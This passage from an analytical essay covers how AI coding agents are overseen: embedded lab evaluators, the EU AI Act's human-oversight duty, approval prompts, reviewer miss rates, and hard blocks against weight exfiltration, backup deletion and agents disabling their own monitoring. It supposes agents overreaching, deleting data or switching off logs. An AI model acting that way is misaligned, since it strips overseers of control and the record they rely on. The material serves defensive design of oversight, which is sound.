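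According to Apollo's summary of its terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

These conditions make it hard to learn how staff get around rules. Kirlappos and colleagues heard about so many workarounds partly because employees could speak to them in confidence. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to describe a common workaround to an assessor might first have to tell the company about the conversation. The assessors could still find the workaround if they have access to the right logs, but they mainly study the models' behavior rather than the engineers'.

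OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised, but still welcomes it because nobody forced the company to do it.

There is no standard way to pay for such work either. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges this and announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A partner investing that much would almost certainly care about its relationship with Anthropic. But Anthropic is right that evaluators with this kind of access can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which is hard to do from outside.

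For rules on agents, an assessor could draw a random sample of internal sessions and publish how often people worked without a required protection. Competitors couldn't use that percentage to build a better model, so a lab would have little excuse to redact it. METR has already published some findings on internal agents. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

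### The European duty of human oversight

Most companies that use agents will never have assessors in the office, but some in the European Union will be legally required to have people oversee their agents. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

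The duty doesn't apply yet. As the law firm VdA explains, amendments to the Act postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for systems built into products to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and credit decisions, so an agent that ranks job applicants could fall under the duty, while one that edits a company's website normally would not.

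*Article 14* directly addresses people who approve too readily. The system must reach its users in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation properly, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

Awareness of the risks is a weak safeguard. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, developers who knew about the risks were no more careful than the rest. A provider could add a warning about over-reliance to the manual, and an overseer could read it, agree with it and keep approving the agent's actions without checking them.

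The requirement that people can oversee the system *effectively* is more promising, because an authority could ask for evidence. A provider might show that overseers caught most of the errors planted in a realistic test, at the pace and workload the customer will use. The requirement doesn't specify such a test, so a lot depends on the standards and on how authorities apply them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where in most cases two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is manageable because each decision is important, the reviewers have something specific to compare, and the system can wait. None of this is true of an agent that runs 200 commands in an afternoon.

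### Agents on a user's own machine

All of these duties assume that some company controls the agent. But someone who downloads an open-source agent such as OpenClaw can change its code. If the developer has built in a permission prompt, the user can delete it or download a version that someone else has already removed it from.

The company that supplies the underlying model may still have some control if the model runs on its servers, because it can refuse some of the agent's requests or close the account. But the company sees only what the agent sends, which may not include the contents of the scripts the agent runs or what they do to the user's files. The user can also switch to another supplier.

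Even this control disappears when the user also downloads the model and runs it at home. The provider then has no account to close and no log it can read. A licence can still forbid dangerous uses, but the provider would learn of a breach only if the user talked about it or the harm became public. The prohibition is therefore fully unenforceable, and a stricter licence would not change that.

The systems an agent connects to can still set conditions, as employers did for personal phones. A bank can cap daily payments, and a code-hosting site can require a physical security key before anyone deletes a project. These limits work regardless of which agent the customer runs or how it is set up.

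This approach has gaps too. A bank that sends a confirmation code to the customer's phone gains little if the agent can read the phone's messages. The approach also protects only the system that sets the condition. No outside party can stop an agent from deleting the photographs on its owner's laptop, though the owner has at least accepted that risk, unlike strangers whom the agent attacks or defrauds.

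### Should a person have to approve every action?

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Critics reply that AI companies profit when agents work unattended, and that removing the duty to approve also removes a person who is responsible for the result.

The experiment with paid testers supports Anthropic's claim as worded, but it is evidence only against requiring users to approve every action. Yan's participants did much better with a few plainly worded requests. A law requiring plainly worded approval requests for a short list of serious actions might well make people safer.

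The critics are right about Anthropic's financial interest, and Anthropic ran the experiment itself, so it would be good for an independent group to repeat it, preferably with developers working on their own code. But we shouldn't assume the result is wrong, especially since the developer surveys found something similar.

A company that sells agents could also benefit from mandatory approval. After an accident, the company could say that the engineer using the agent had approved the action. The engineer would then be responsible for hundreds of commands whose effects the approval prompts didn't show.

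The objection about responsibility is stronger than the one about profit. Without approvals, an accident may involve a vendor that trained the reviewer, an administrator who chose the settings and an engineer who wrote an unclear request, and each can plausibly blame the others. Requiring approvals at least puts the approver's name in the log.

Naming a responsible person is useful only if that person could have prevented the accident. A company can make one person responsible for what an agent can reach, which logins it has, and who may grant exceptions. That person makes perhaps a few such decisions a month and has time to think about them. If the agent then deletes a database it should never have been able to open, the company knows whose decision to examine. That person can also refuse a risky request, whereas an engineer with 200 approval prompts mostly wants to get through them.

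Lawmakers could require companies to name the responsible person, keep logs, and test whether their oversight catches planted errors, without deciding how often an agent must stop and ask. A small firm would find the testing burdensome, so it would make sense to require it only for agents that can seriously harm other people.

### Where one breach is enough

For some harms, even a good automatic reviewer is not enough. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of real overreaching actions in its test. If an agent tried three different ways to do something forbidden, and the reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one got through would be 43%. Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer that refuses one will often refuse a similar one, but even a 17% chance is too high for an action that must never happen.

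| Harm | Why one breach is enough | A suitable block |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody outside gets a copy of the model's weights | Nobody can recall the copy | Agent accounts can't read the full weights, and the network stops very large transfers |
| An agent deletes the data and its backups | There is nothing left to restore | A separate account, which no agent can use, controls the backups |
| An agent sends away a large sum of money | The recipient may be impossible to trace | The payment system caps the total, not just each payment |
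| An agent turns off its own monitoring | Later breaches leave no trace | The logs go to a system that the agent can't change |

Protecting the logs matters even if the agent does no other harm at the time, because the company relies on them to enforce its other rules.

Blocks like these will sometimes stop legitimate work. A lab occasionally has to move its model weights, and an administrator may need to delete an old backup. The lab can let two people jointly lift the block for one task, with access ending automatically. These requests will be rare enough for them to read what they are approving, but each time the lab will again rely on their attention.

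Most of what a coding agent does needs nothing this strict. If it makes a bad edit in a project under version control, the engineer can restore the old file. If a lab required two signatures for such edits, its engineers would soon look for a way around the rule.
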